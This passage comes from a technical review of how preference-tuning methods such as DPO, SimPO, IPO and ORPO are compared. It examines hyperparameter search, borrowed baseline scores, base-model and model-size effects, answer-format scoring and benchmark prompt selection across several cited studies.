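ORPO and ASFT also lacked a β, so researchers had one fewer way to tune them. Gorbatovski and colleagues added it by multiplying the log-odds by β inside the preference term. Setting β to 1 gives the original loss. With a smaller β, the model keeps learning for longer from pairs it already orders correctly. For example, when the log-odds gap reaches 4, a pair's weight in the next update drops from 0.5 to 0.018 if β is 1, but only to 0.12 if β is 0.5.

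They compared the best β with β = 1, using the best learning rate they had found for the original loss. On AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, tuning β added 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ORPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4.

Some of this gain could come from trying more settings. ORPO's grid had 24 combinations with β and four without it. If each AlpacaEval 2 score has a random error of about 0.8 points, similar to the standard error for these models, the 20 extra tries would add around 0.7 points to the best score by luck. That is well short of the 3.46-point gain, though training noise could increase the amount due to luck.

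Adding β raised ORPO's score enough to move it from behind DPO to ahead of it. ORPO's best score in this set-up was 28.3, compared with 26.8 for DPO, but without β it would have scored about 24.8.

### What the common search found

The full comparison covered eight methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO scored between 26.8 and 28.3 on AlpacaEval 2, while ASFT and three less common methods, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, scored between 20.8 and 23.2. The losses of the higher-scoring four depend on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, while the others raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues consider this the main cause of the difference in results, though the size of that difference varied with the base model.

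The searches weren't equally large. According to the grids in the paper's appendix, SimPO had seven combinations on this base model because the researchers tried only one learning rate, while DPO and IPO had 18 each, ASFT and Cal-DPO 24, APO-Zero 28 and NCA 36. This makes the gap between the two groups more convincing, because the methods in the lower-scoring group had at least as many tries as any in the top group. But the order within the top group is less convincing, since SimPO was only 0.6 points behind ORPO with less than a third as many tries.

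The researchers also took each method's best score on the benchmark they reported. ORPO ranked first of the four methods by best score but last by the average of its three best settings, with 25.7 compared with 26.2 for DPO, 27.0 for SimPO and 27.1 for IPO. Either ORPO's good settings cover a small area of the grid or its top score was partly luck. Repeated runs at its best setting could show which.

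A search on this scale takes a lot of compute. Together, all the experiments took about 651 GPU-days on Nvidia A100 chips, with each training run using eight chips for three to six hours.

### Settings from another model or dataset

One way to save money is to tune on a small model and reuse the result on a larger one. Mahadik and colleagues tested this with nine combinations they had run at every size. They took the combination with the highest average over all eleven benchmarks at one size and evaluated it at another. They scored the outcome by regret, which is 0 if the reused combination is the best of the nine for the new model and 1 if it is the worst.

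How close two models were in size didn't predict whether the best setting for one would work for the other. The 0.6B model's best setting had zero regret at 1.7B, but the 1.7B model's best setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, almost the worst possible choice. The 8B model's best setting worked well at 4B, with a regret of 0.03, while the 4B model's best setting had a regret of 0.78 at 14B.

Changing the preference data caused similar problems. The researchers kept the same SFT models and repeated the nine combinations on UltraFeedback instead of Dolci, the dataset used in their main runs.

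| Model size | Regret when the best Dolci setting is used on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

At 8B and 14B, the best of the nine settings for each dataset was the worst for the other. The best learning rate and β were 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 on Dolci, and 4×10⁻⁶ and 0.04 on UltraFeedback. Both settings have the same ratio of learning rate to β, so keeping that ratio fixed wouldn't have prevented the mismatch. The number of updates may explain part of the difference. One pass took about 2,031 updates on Dolci but only 469 on UltraFeedback, and a shorter run may need larger updates. Copying settings from another paper is equally risky whether the difference comes from the content of the data or the amount.

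These experiments cover only DPO. But Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that a method's best β varied widely between tasks. For ORPO, it was between 0.2 and 0.7 in the chat experiments, but 0.001 when they trained a Qwen model on maths.

### Cheaper ways to choose settings

Another shortcut is to choose the setting with the lowest validation loss, which is the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. This requires no judge or generated answers, but in Mahadik and colleagues' main experiments it gave an average regret of 0.53 over all benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

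One reason is that β is part of the loss. In the earlier example about President Bush, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss from 0.513 to 0.371, although the model's probabilities stay the same. Comparing learning rates only at a fixed β removes this problem, but the loss was still unreliable. Its rank correlation with the average benchmark result ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five sizes. The share of training pairs that the model ordered correctly, which doesn't depend on the scale of β, predicted benchmark results well at the two smallest sizes but not at the three larger ones.

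Checking real benchmarks partway through training worked better. After 600 steps, about 30% of a full run, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that led at step 600 also finished first. A researcher could therefore train nine settings 30% of the way and finish only the best two. That takes about as much training as 4.1 full runs, instead of nine.

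Stopping earlier is riskier. For the 1.7B model on UltraFeedback, the correlation on chat benchmarks was only 0.08 after 96 steps but 0.72 after 144. The checkpoints also came from full-length runs, in which the learning rate was still fairly high at that point, so a short run that lowers its learning rate to zero by step 600 might give a different ranking. Judging many checkpoints also adds computing time, and evaluation took 29% of the total in this study.

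Automated search can choose which settings to try next, but it needs enough runs to learn from. Mahadik and colleagues simulated several search algorithms on their recorded results. With a budget of about two full runs, none did detectably better than random choice. With eight times that budget, one algorithm, CQR, beat random choice in all four versions of the simulation.

### Borrowed baselines

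Some papers copy the published scores of older methods instead of tuning those methods themselves. Jang (2024) partly did this in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, which presents a variant of DPO that keeps the model closer to its reference on pairs the reference already orders well than on other pairs. Jang trained DPO and SimPO, but when their AlpacaEval 2 scores were lower than those in the SimPO paper, Jang reported the published scores instead. For ORPO and KTO, Jang reported only published scores.

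| Starting model and preference data | DPO | SimPO | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT, UltraFeedback | 15.1 (published) | 21.4 (published) | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 25.1 (Jang's run) | not reported | 34.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairs made from its own answers | 40.3 (published) | 44.7 (published) | 43.6 |

Jang describes the substitution as a step towards a fair comparison. It favours the baseline in one respect, because taking the higher of two scores can only reduce MIPO's lead. If a better published DPO score exists, MIPO can't win easily just because the new DPO run was poor.

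But the replaced scores contained useful information. Suppose DPO's published score is 15 and a new run gets 12. The new run may have used poor settings for DPO, in which case using the published score is reasonable. Or the training software or the evaluation may lower every model's score, in which case MIPO lost points too and the comparison is unfair to it. If the table included both scores, readers could begin to tell which explanation is right.

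The rule also doesn't help where no published score exists. Against published DPO scores, MIPO led by 6.9 points on Mistral and by 3.3 on Llama with pairs made from Llama's own answers. Its lead was widest, at 9.1 points, in the one setting where the DPO score came from Jang's own run. MIPO may help more with those data, but the size of this lead depends on how well Jang tuned DPO.

For MT-Bench, instead of reusing published scores, Jang downloaded the DPO and SimPO models from the SimPO paper, generated new answers and had GPT-4 grade them. On Mistral, DPO scored 7.01 and SimPO 7.05, while the SimPO paper had reported 7.3 for both. On Llama, they scored 7.79 and 7.72, compared with 8.0 for both in the SimPO paper. MIPO scored 7.12 on Mistral and 7.92 on Llama. It therefore came first on both base models when Jang evaluated all three methods, but would have come last against the published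 scores.

The margins are too small to show that MIPO is better, but they illustrate why reusing a reported score is risky even when the model is exactly the same. Downloading the model and scoring it again removes differences in evaluation, although it can't correct for a weak training run.

### A search that favoured DPO

Newer methods don't always win these comparisons. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained model Falcon2-11B to solve school maths problems. They used correct solution steps as chosen answers and made rejected ones by changing the digits at random, so "48/2 = 24" might become "32/4 = 19". After SFT, the model solved 55.4% of the GSM8K test problems. DPO raised this to 58.9%, while IPO reached 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%.

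Lahlou and colleagues write that the variants didn't improve on DPO "even with extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately". But according to their appendix, they tuned DPO more extensively than IPO and KTO. For DPO, they chose the optimiser on a smaller model, then tuned the learning rate, β and the number of passes through the data. For IPO and KTO, they tuned only β and kept the learning rate and single pass they had chosen for DPO.

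Lahlou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of settings for ORPO, but only three learning rates: 10⁻⁸, 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁶. Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO's best values after SFT in the hundredfold gap between the last two. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Lahlou and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and often needs a higher learning rate. Still, their search selected a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, 800 times smaller than DPO's, and the smallest weight tested for the preference term. With these settings, ORPO scored 55.42%, against 55.43% for SFT alone. This run probably changed the model very little, so it is weak evidence about what ORPO can do. In the maths experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which used a wider search, a 7B Qwen model solved 83% of GSM8K problems with either ORPO or DPO.

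Lahlou and colleagues also chose settings by their accuracy on the GSM8K test set, the same problems they used for the final comparison. Every method could benefit from this, but a method tried with more settings could benefit more. Their result supports the conclusion that DPO beat IPO and KTO at a learning rate chosen for DPO, but it doesn't establish which method is best when each is tuned separately.

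### The case for default settings

One reasonable objection to this much tuning is that many people copy a recipe, run it once and use the model. For them, a comparison at default settings is more realistic than one that required hundreds of GPU-days, and a method that works without adjustment has an advantage.

A method's default settings usually come from somebody's earlier search. For a new method, that search may have used the same models and benchmarks as the paper that introduces it. Running every method at its defaults can then mean comparing a method tuned for the test with others tuned for something else.

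Experiments by Mahadik and colleagues show that a good default on one dataset can be a poor one on another. Of the nine DPO settings tested, the best for the 8B model on Dolci was the worst on UltraFeedback. If a developer had made that setting the default, a rival method would have looked better than it should on UltraFeedback, while on Dolci it would have been compared with DPO at its strongest. For the 0.6B model, the best setting on Dolci was also the best on UltraFeedback. A comparison at default settings on one model and one dataset therefore describes that combination, and may not predict what a user with different data will get.

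A fairer test of defaults would fix them before any results were known, then use them on several base models and datasets. It could reveal a difference that doesn't show up when comparing best scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, the average of DPO's three best settings was 0.7 points below its top score, compared with 2.6 points for ORPO.

A method's defaults also include its number of training stages. For a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B trained with UltraFeedback, SFT followed by DPO is a better choice than ORPO run exactly as published, without a separate SFT stage (23.4 against 14.8). There is much less reason to prefer DPO if ORPO also gets an SFT stage.

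## Choosing base models and model sizes

Even a carefully tuned comparison measures the gap between two methods only on the base model it used. Several studies have repeated a comparison on other base models, and the rankings often changed. It is hard to tell whether the base model caused these changes, because the settings, the preference data or the model's earlier training usually differed too.

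### Four settings in the SimPO paper

Meng and colleagues tested each method on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each family, they used a pretrained model that they had put through SFT themselves and an instruction-tuned release. The table adds two settings to those shown earlier and gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B after SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
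|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

Of these five methods, SimPO came first and DPO second in every column, but the order of the other three varied. ORPO beat IPO on both Mistral models, by 2.9 and 4.2 points, and lost to it on both Llama models, by 2.2 and 7.1 points. Someone who tested only one model family would have found one of the two consistently better and missed the reversal.

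A later paper, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), reports the same reversal in MT-Bench scores for instruction-tuned models. On Mistral, ORPO scored 9.1 and IPO 8.4, but on Llama 3, ORPO scored 8.8 and IPO 9.1. IPO also led by 0.3 on Gemma 2. On Qwen 2.5, all ten preference methods scored between 8.8 and 9.1, so a test on that model alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

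The reversal may partly reflect how far each method was from its best settings on each model, although it looks like an effect of the model family. IPO has a strength setting, like DPO's β, and the smallest value Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched lower and got their best IPO results at 0.001, on both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also improved ORPO by removing its SFT term and adding a β. After these changes, IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate of all eight methods on Mistral, where it had previously lost to ORPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, IPO and ORPO were about 0.1 points apart.

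### SimPO's lead over DPO

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points in all four of Meng and colleagues' settings but did not lead on Tülu 3, so a lead that is consistent across one paper's settings may not hold on other base models.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by applying SFT to a pretrained Llama model. For the preference pairs, they used answers from Qwen 2.5 3B as chosen and those from the weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B as rejected. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks was 57.2 at the start, 63.4 after DPO and 62.4 after SimPO. Geng and colleagues note that the developers of Tülu 3 also found slightly smaller gains with SimPO.

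Most of DPO's one-point lead came from AlpacaEval 2. Over the other ten benchmarks, its average lead was only 0.3 points, and SimPO did better on four of them. In the original paper, SimPO led on AlpacaEval 2, so the two studies disagree directly. The next table compares length-controlled win rates on that benchmark for models of about the same size from the Llama 3 generation.

| Study | Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
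|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B after SFT | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 26.8 | 27.7 | 0.9 |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 36.1 | 28.4 | −7.7 |

SimPO's lead varies by 12 points among these closely related models, but switching from Mistral to Llama in the SimPO paper changed the lead by at most 2.6 points. So for this pair of methods, the SFT stage, the preference data and the hyperparameter search seem to matter more than the model family.

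The hyperparameter search may explain some of SimPO's poor result on Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues tried β values from 2 to 10, which includes the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, but no learning rate above 3 × 10⁻⁷. Meng and colleagues used 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for SimPO on their two Llama models. However, the Tülu 3 runs used at least 100,000 pairs, more than the roughly 61,000 in UltraFeedback, so a lower learning rate may not have been a disadvantage.

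### Three base models with a common search

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide better evidence about base models because they retuned all eight methods on each one. They call DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO pairwise because their losses depend on the gap between the two answers' scores. They call the other four methods (NCA, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and ASFT) pointwise. The table shows two methods of each type. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and "AH" is the win rate on Arena-Hard.

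| Method | Type | Llama 3.2 3B: LC | AH | Llama 3.1 8B: LC | AH | Mistral 7B: LC | AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 15.9 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 23.1 | 22.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 22.5 | 12.7 |

With the 3B model, the eight methods had similar win rates and overlapping error margins. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise method on both benchmarks. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places in a ranking by chance one time in 70, because there are 70 possible sets of four among eight methods.

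No pairwise method was best in every comparison. On Mistral, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate, but SimPO beat it by 6.4 points on Arena-Hard. These results support using pairwise losses for models with around 7 or 8 billion parameters, but they give little reason to choose one over another.

The Mistral results also show how much a ranking can change when the base model stays the same. Meng and colleagues had used the same pretrained model, with UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for the preference pairs. SimPO led IPO by 9.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 in their tests, but IPO led by about 1.5 in the later study. This change of about 11 points is larger than any change in the gap between the two methods across the SimPO paper's four settings.

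### Why the gap might depend on model size

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses make a model spend some of its capacity on something that doesn't affect the ranking of answers. Suppose a model gives the chosen answer a score of 5 and the rejected answer a score of 3. A pairwise loss like DPO's depends only on the difference, so its value is

$$-\log \sigma(5-3) = 0.127$$

A pointwise loss like ASFT's also penalises the rejected answer's high score:

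$$-\log \sigma(5) - \log \sigma(-3) = 3.06$$

If the model lowers both scores by 4, to 1 and −1, the order of the answers and the gap between them don't change, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.127, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Training with a pointwise loss therefore pushes the model to remove any offset that both answers to a prompt share.

This extra work should matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. If a task is easy, the model has enough capacity for both jobs. If it is very hard, the model can't learn the difficult pairs with either type of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat summarising Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B as an easy case and general chat with the same model as a hard one. On the summarising task, seven of the eight methods won over 90% of comparisons and ASFT won 87%. They also trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units on artificial preferences,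 with and without a shared offset on half of the prompts, and report that the results support their explanation.

A separate check used maths problems with fixed answers, so no judge model could affect the result. The researchers started from pretrained Qwen 2.5 models, applied SFT and preference tuning, and averaged the success rates on six maths tests.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
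| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | 29.0% | 30.8% |

At 7B, the scores of pointwise and pairwise losses overlapped, with Cal-DPO and ASFT scoring higher than SimPO. At 14B, all four pairwise losses scored higher than the pointwise ones, and the average gap between the two types grew from 0.8 points at 7B to 1.5. This supports the broad claim that model size can change how clearly the two types separate. But on GSM8K, the easiest of the six tests, Cal-DPO, a pointwise loss, scored highest at 14B.

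The explanation is plausible but too flexible. Mistral 7B showed a clear separation on chat and Qwen 2.5 7B showed none on maths, so a model's size alone doesn't determine whether a task is of intermediate difficulty. If researchers decide how difficult a task is only after seeing the results, they can make the explanation fit either outcome. They could test it better by measuring difficulty first, for instance by how many preference pairs the starting model already orders correctly, and then predicting where the gap should appear. The explanation also implies pointwise losses should catch up on UltraFeedback when models become large enough, but the researchers used their largest model, which had 14 billion parameters, only for maths.

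### A reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li tested model size more directly, with software called OXRL that runs every method through the same code. The base models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All training used GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, for which each model generated its own preference pairs. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and β was 0.1 for every preference method that uses it. The table gives the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model solved under strict matching, which counts a correct number only if it is in the required format.

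| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

SimPO was 15.7 points behind SFT at 1.5B and 9.4 points ahead at 7B. Among the methods Li ran at both sizes, SimPO went from last to first and SFT from first to last. Li writes that the order completely reversed, which is nearly right, but IPO stayed ahead of KTO. A version of GRPO had the highest score at 1.5B, 58.0%, but Li didn't run it at 3B or 7B.

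Li concludes that rankings at 3 billion parameters or fewer don't predict behaviour at 7 billion, and recommends SimPO for models with 7 billion or more parameters when training with LoRA. The warning about small models is sensible, but the study only weakly supports the SimPO recommendation.

One problem is that Li's comparison ran SimPO with a β of 0.1. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO result with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths at 20, which was the highest value they tried and 200 times Li's. Li also used 0.1 for DPO, but that was the best DPO value Gorbatovski and colleagues found on the same model.

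SimPO's loss combines β with a margin γ, which Li set to 0.5. The chosen answer reaches the margin when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β. With Li's settings, this target gap is 5, which makes the chosen answer's tokens about 148 times as probable as the rejected answer's, in geometric mean. The SimPO paper used target gaps between 0.12 and 0.8, or 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable. Because Li's target is so distant, training hardly reduces the weight of pairs that the model has already learnt. When the gap grows from 0 to 1, a pair's weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 with Li's settings, but from 0.80 to 0.25 with those that Meng and colleagues used for Llama 3 Instruct. The small models might have done much better with SimPO at a normal β.

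Gorbatovski and colleagues chose settings separately for each method and tested Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K maths problems. DPO solved 83.0% at 7B and 87.3% at 14B, while SimPO solved 78.9% and 85.9%. The ranking did not reverse between these two sizes, though the starting models and training data differed from Li's.

### Accuracy and answer format

Strict matching makes the 3B results especially hard to interpret. The starting model scored 10.7% under strict matching but 62.9% under flexible matching, which accepts the number in other formats. It could solve many of the problems but usually wrote the answers in the wrong format. Li also reports flexible scores, some from earlier single runs.

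| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.6% | 44.3% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 42.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.3% | not run | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | not reported | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 43.1% | 40.6% | 81.0% |

At 3B, SFT raised the strict score by about 8 points but lowered the flexible score by about 19, so whether training improved the model depends on which score one uses. At 7B, DPO ranked first under flexible matching, and SimPO dropped to fourth of the five methods, less than a point above SFT.

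SimPO's strict score at 7B was 4.9 points higher than its flexible score. Li interprets this as very reliable formatting, but the gap could also arise if flexible matching takes the last number in a response. A model that gives the right answer and then writes another number could then pass the strict test and fail the flexible one. Reading some of the responses would show whether this happened.

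SFT still fell from first at 1.5B to last at 7B under flexible matching. DPO trailed SFT by 5.8 points at 1.5B and 1.4 at 3B, but led it by 4.7 at 7B. This reversal is more convincing than SimPO's rise because it doesn't depend on the required format or on an unusual β.

The training data could still explain this result. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, which were the same at every size, while the preference methods used answers from the model itself. A 1.5B model may learn much more from the reference solutions than a 7B model that already solves three-quarters of the test problems. Geng and colleagues found a similar limit on SFT when they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on answers from Qwen models of different sizes. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, whereas DPO helped even with pairs from weaker models. To test the effect of the loss, Li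 could have run SFT on the chosen answers from the preference pairs at each size.

### Full training, LoRA and chance

Li trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B. To check whether this caused the reversal, Li repeated SFT, DPO and SimPO at 3B with LoRA, and the results were close to those of full training. Li concludes that size caused the reversal. But Li did not fully train the 7B model, so LoRA may still have a different effect at that size.

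Two of the 3B results also need checking. With LoRA, SFT scored 18.04% and SimPO 6.90%, exactly the scores Li lists for the original full training runs. This could be a coincidence, but different training procedures rarely give identical results on 1,319 problems. Someone should repeat these runs before using them to rule out LoRA as the cause.

SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at 7B may also be due to chance, because it comes from what was in effect one run of each method. A software fault had made Li's runs identical even when the seeds differed. After fixing it, Li repeated the 1.5B runs and some of the 3B runs, but not the 7B runs. At 1.5B, SimPO averaged 38.7% over three corrected runs, compared with 43.4% originally.

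All of Li's models also came from one family, so the size at which rankings change may differ in another. A comparison that retuned each method at each size and used the same answers for SFT and preference tuning would be more informative, even if it covered only two sizes.

### Pretrained and instruction-tuned starts

Two models of the same size and family can respond differently to preference-based fine-tuning if one has already had more training. Xu and colleagues found that SFT reduced PPO's lead over DPO on Code Llama 13B from 13.6 points to 2.3. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and its variants with SFT, without SFT, and from an instruction-tuned model without further SFT. Across 13 benchmarks, they found that starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. They also report that the preference methods improved maths but gave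 only limited gains on complex reasoning. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that this study used one model size and a fixed β, so it leaves open whether retuning β would change the ranking from each starting point.

The maths finding did not hold in most of the SimPO paper's settings. These are the changes in GSM8K scores, in percentage points, after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Method | Mistral 7B after SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B after SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
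|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −6.4 | −0.2 | −7.7 | −18.9 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −1.1 | −23.7 | −10.5 |
| KTO | +10.4 | −1.7 | −7.4 | −11.7 |
| ORPO | +14.0 | −3.6 | +3.7 | −4.1 |
| SimPO | −5.9 | −5.2 | −14.8 | −18.0 |

Only three of the 20 changes were improvements, all on models that had just had SFT. KTO raised the maths score by 10.4 points on one Mistral model and lowered it by 11.7 on Llama 3 Instruct. A paper that used only one of these two models could report that KTO improves maths performance or that it harms it, depending on which model was chosen.

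These columns differ in training data as well as starting model, because only the instruction-tuned models trained on answers they had written themselves. On AlpacaEval 2, Jang's DPO run on Llama 3 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback's existing answers scored slightly below the starting model (25.1 against 26.0), while the published DPO score with the model's own answers was 40.3. These scores came from different research groups, but they suggest that much of the gain in the instruction-tuned setting came from the new preference data.

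An instruction-tuned release may also have less to gain from more training. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs after removing the answers written by stronger models. DPO raised its average over eight benchmarks only from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered it to 56.1. DPO therefore beat SFT by 8.4 points, but 7.8 of those points came from SFT harming a model that was already better than its examples. A weaker starting model might have learnt from the same answers.

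### What pretraining has already supplied

Preference tuning can bring out an ability that a model acquired in pretraining but rarely displayed, and the apparent gain can be large. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' maths check of Qwen 2.5 7B, the pretrained model solved 22.3% of GSM8K problems, the SFT model 66.8% and the DPO model 83.0%. Some of this rise may have come from learning to write full solutions and put the answer in the expected place. A model's measured score can be far from its ability, since the score of Li's 3B model differed by 52 points between the two ways of reading the same answers.

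Gains from preference tuning also vary between model families. Geng and colleagues applied the same kind of preference data to Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a similar model from a different pretrained family. On GSM8K, DPO added 7.4 points to Tülu and 7.1 to OLMo. On MATH, a harder test, it added 11.4 points to Tülu but only 4.7 to OLMo. The pretraining data could be responsible, but the two models also differed in their SFT data and preference prompts.

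None of these experiments changed the pretraining data while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show how much it contributes. A check that takes less compute is to test the starting model before any preference tuning, giving it worked examples, accepting several answer formats and letting it try each problem more than once. If it catches up with the tuned model, the tuning mostly changed how the model answers. If a large gap remains, the case that the model learnt something new is stronger.

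### Choosing a set of base models

The right set of models depends on the claim. A developer who wants to improve one particular model should compare the methods on that model, at its full size and from the same starting point. Results on five other models can help the developer choose which methods to try, but they can't replace that test.

A claim about base models in general needs evidence from several model families. The SimPO paper reports that SimPO beats DPO in four settings, but these cover only two families, so they are not four independent confirmations. SimPO's average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.85 points on Mistral and 4.1 on Llama. Treating the four settings as independent would give a mean lead of 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.8. Treating the two families as the observations gives the same mean but an interval of ±11 points, because two families give little information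 about how much the lead varies between families. Adding Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models would help more than adding further versions of Llama.

A claim about the effect of model size requires at least two sizes from one family, trained with the same method. If the largest model has to be trained with LoRA, the smaller ones should have LoRA runs too. It also helps to vary the starting model and the preference data independently. Researchers can take one pretrained model after SFT and one instruction-tuned model, and train each on two preference datasets. The four combinations show whether the ranking of methods changes with the starting model, the data or only a particular combination of the two.

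The base model that researchers used to develop a method should not count as a test of whether the method works on others. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) used Llama 3 8B to test 13 ways of cleaning preference data before DPO, then took two that had done well and tried them on four other base models. One removes a pair when most of a group of six reward models disagree with its label. It improved the average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets with Llama 3 8B, and in 11 of the 16 combinations of dataset and other base model. The other method, which keeps the most complex prompts, improved the score on three of the four datasets with Llama 3 8B and in seven of the 16 other combinations. Some decline is likely whenever researchers pick the best of many methods on one model, because they partly select for luck and for a good fit to that model.

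A short trial can show whether a base model is suitable for the test. The Reddit summaries were so easy for Llama 3.2 3B that most methods scored between 90 and 93%. With Qwen 2.5 3B, strict matching failed to capture most of what the model could do. In both cases, a small gap between methods is weak evidence of how they would compare on a more suitable task.

The models in these comparisons are also old and small by current standards. They date from 2023 and 2024, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. Mahadik and colleagues used the newer Qwen3 family, but only with DPO. Someone choosing a method for a 2026 model with 70 billion parameters would have to extrapolate from older and smaller models. With a small budget, testing two or three methods on that model would be better than rerunning a long list on Mistral 7B.

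Small models are still useful for finding mistakes in the code and ruling out settings that fail completely. In Li's study, a DPO run on one Nvidia H100 chip took about 20 minutes at 1.5B and six hours at 7B with LoRA, so about 18 small runs fit in the time of one 7B run. But dropping a method because it came last at 1.5B is risky unless its settings were properly tuned, which SimPO's were not in that study.

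## Choosing benchmarks and prompts

Two researchers can test the same trained models and name different winners because they used different prompts. In an invented example, A's answers beat B's on 60% of writing prompts but only 45% of coding prompts. If a fraction $w$ of the test is writing and the rest is coding, A's overall win rate in per cent is

$$60w + 45(1-w)$$

A scores 55.5% and wins when the prompts are 70% writing and 30% coding, but scores 49.5% and narrowly loses when those proportions are reversed. A wins only if writing makes up more than a third of the prompts. Adding prompts in the same proportions wouldn't settle the disagreement, because each researcher would only measure their own mix more precisely.

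### Where the prompts come from

The simplest way to build a prompt set is to sample what people type into a chatbot, but the mix then depends on who uses it. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were bare greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time, although the two answers often barely differed. Visitors also asked how many r's are in "strawberry" 205 times. A random sample of these prompts represents the site's visitors well, but a company's customers or the general public may want different things.

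Another approach is to filter prompts for difficulty. For Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues kept prompts in which GPT-4 Turbo found at least six of seven qualities, including domain knowledge, problem-solving and real-world use. They also dropped whole topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. The gap between models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku tended to widen on prompts with more of these qualities.

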